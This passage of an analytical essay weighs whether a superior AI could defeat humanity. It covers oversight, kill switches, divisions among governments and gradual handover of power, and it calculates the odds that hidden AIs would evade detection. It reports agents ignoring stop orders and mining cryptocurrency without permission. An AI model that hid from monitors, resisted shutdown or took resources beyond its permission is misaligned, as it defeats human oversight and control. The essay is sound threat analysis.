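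Fortune (2026) describes two incidents from early that year. One AI agent ignored its user's repeated instructions to stop, and she had to shut it down. Another, in China, reportedly used the computers it was running on to mine cryptocurrency. Fortune points out that AI developers, unlike operators of critical infrastructure, have no duty to report such incidents or let outsiders investigate them.

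People noticed in both cases, which is mildly encouraging. But we would never hear about incidents nobody noticed, so we can't use these two cases to estimate what share people catch.

Barak and Edelman's better argument for optimism is that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. Students can follow proofs they could never have discovered. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly suggest using simpler, more reliable AIs to oversee more capable ones. Such oversight works best when a system has to show its reasoning and the overseer knows what a good answer looks like. It works less well for judging whether a system that behaves perfectly would keep doing so if it had more power.

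The number of AIs matters as much as how closely people watch them. Suppose an AI has to stay hidden for ten years while it gathers resources, and people have a 20% chance of catching it each year. Its chance of staying hidden for all ten years is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If ten AIs try this independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 68%. If people had a 50% chance of catching each AI every year, the chance that at least one succeeds would fall to about 1%.

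Attempts by different AIs wouldn't really be independent. After catching one AI, people would presumably watch the others more closely, which would lower the risk. But if several AIs were copies of the same model, a check that missed one might also miss the rest.

### Whether people would act together

Hoel treats humanity as a single player, but the world has about 200 governments, many of which distrust each other. *Stop AI now* says that before the world could stop developing AI, the US government would have to decide to stop and agree on a method with China and perhaps a few other countries. The rest of the world would then have to join in. The essay says the whole process would probably take a long time. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* that some officials in Washington share their concerns but can't do much unless many more officials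 in the US and abroad join them. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that events may move much faster than human institutions can.

A clever AI could gain a lot from divisions among its opponents, as Cortés did in Mexico. A government that is losing a war might accept help from an AI it doesn't trust. The AI might also be able to fight its opponents one at a time, and under Lanchester's square law they would be much weaker that way than if they fought together.

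Stopping an AI may not require everyone to act. A company can shut down its own data centre without asking any government or other company. Only a few organisations have the hardware and electricity to run large AI systems, so a small group could stop most of these systems.

AIs might not act together. Hoel expects many specialised systems rather than one superintelligence. They would have different owners and jobs, and some might obstruct an AI that tried to seize power. This would protect people only if enough of the other systems stayed on people's side. Competing AIs could still do people great harm.

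### Whether people have a simple way to win

Switching the AI off is a simple winning strategy if the AI runs on a few known computers, and it worked for the user whose agent ignored her.

A large AI system is much harder to shut down. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no button can shut off AI. Companies can turn off individual servers, but the strongest AI systems run across many computers. Developers are therefore experimenting with several layers of defence that detect suspicious behaviour, stop the agents involved and shut down the resources they need. According to Axios, researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

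Switching off AI also does more harm as people rely on it more. If hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on the same system, turning it off could kill people. Officials might hesitate, especially if they weren't sure the AI was dangerous. The plan would be easy to describe but much harder to carry out, like the advice to "avoid serious blunders" against the Leela bots.

People might also hope to exploit a weakness in the AI. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that Stockfish misjudges. In one, White has extra pieces but can't make progress, because Black can move the king back and forth forever. A person can quickly see that this is a draw, while Stockfish rates the position as winning for White. Stockfish still beats everyone, since people can rarely steer a game into such a position. The essay concludes that an AI could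 have obvious blind spots and still win a struggle for control.

The example can also support the opposite view. Chess players call a position like Black's a fortress, and people may be able to build something similar before any conflict starts. Barak and Edelman suggest using AI to produce much more software with a mathematical proof that it does what its designers intended. No amount of intelligence can overcome a correct proof, but the proof covers only what the designers wrote down, and an attacker may find something they left out, such as a person with a password.

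Yudkowsky and Soares think people can win simply by not building a superior AI. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* explains, the conditional in their book's title applies to superintelligence built with anything like current techniques. An AI that nobody has built can't defeat this plan, but it is difficult to get everyone to follow it, including companies and governments that expect to gain a lot by building one.

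### Whether people would hand over resources voluntarily

Another reader told Hoel that he had imagined the wrong scenario, because people may give AI control without it ever having to break out of a box and fight. The reader cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who imagines people unable to resist leaving every decision to a superior AI, until they are as helpless without it as we would be without electricity.

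Even Narayanan, who expects people to stay in control, seems to accept part of this. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, he said in an interview that company bosses may soon leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. *Control Inversion*, a paper discussed in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), argues that advanced AI will absorb power from people instead of giving them more.

Fisher explains in *Liberty by Design* that governments, companies and armies still need people to work for them, and those people can refuse. Most soldiers wouldn't fire on civilians even if ordered to. Fisher is mainly worried about human leaders who no longer need anyone's cooperation, but a hostile AI in charge of a fully automated army wouldn't face this check either.

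Narayanan and Kapoor reply that businesses have good reasons to keep control, because a poorly supervised AI will make expensive mistakes. They point to self-driving cars, where Waymo has been careful and successful while some less cautious competitors have failed. Barak and Edelman doubt that company boards would blindly trust an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could explain.

These incentives should work well against AI that makes visible mistakes. They work less well against an AI that performs excellently for years, because each success is a reason to give it more responsibility. A board could also refuse to appoint an AI as chief executive but still follow all of its advice.

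Under Tullock's formula, an AI that achieves k times as much as people do with each unit of resources has an even chance of winning once it controls a share 1/(1 + k) of the total. If k is 4, the AI needs 20% of all resources. If k is 10, it needs about 9%, and if k is 100, about 1%. If k is large, then, people could give an AI an even chance by handing over only a small share of their resources. But nobody knows what k would be for a superior AI, and the formula assumes that both sides use everything they have.

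### Necessarily, probably or possibly

A superior AI would not necessarily prevail. A brilliant AI would have no way to win, for example, if it ran on a single computer with no network connection and its owners ignored its advice and switched it off after an hour. Hoel's drone and the lone king in chess are other examples.

Some people who worry about superintelligence say only that it would probably be decisive. Malo Bourgon, the head of Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that someone with an AI as far above us as we are above ants would "in principle, probably have a decisive advantage". He was talking about whoever controlled the AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI that acted for itself.

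A superior AI could prevail. To rule this out, someone would have to show that people have a plan that works against anything the AI might do, and that they would follow it. Nobody has shown this for an AI already in wide use.

Forecasts by people in the field don't show whether a superior AI would probably prevail. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reports that in September 2025 Dario Amodei put the chance of things going "really really badly" at 25%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he also writes that he believes deeply in humanity's ability to prevail. His 25% covers every way AI could go badly wrong, including misuse by people, and it allows for the chance that no AI ever turns hostile. The probability that a hostile and superior AI would win could therefore be much higher or lower than 25%.

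In some situations, the arguments do support a conclusion about who would probably win. An AI would probably win if it were far better than people at planning, it already ran much of the economy or the armed forces, and people couldn't turn it off without disaster. People would probably win if they discovered the AI's intentions while it still depended on computers and electricity that they controlled, provided they were willing to act.
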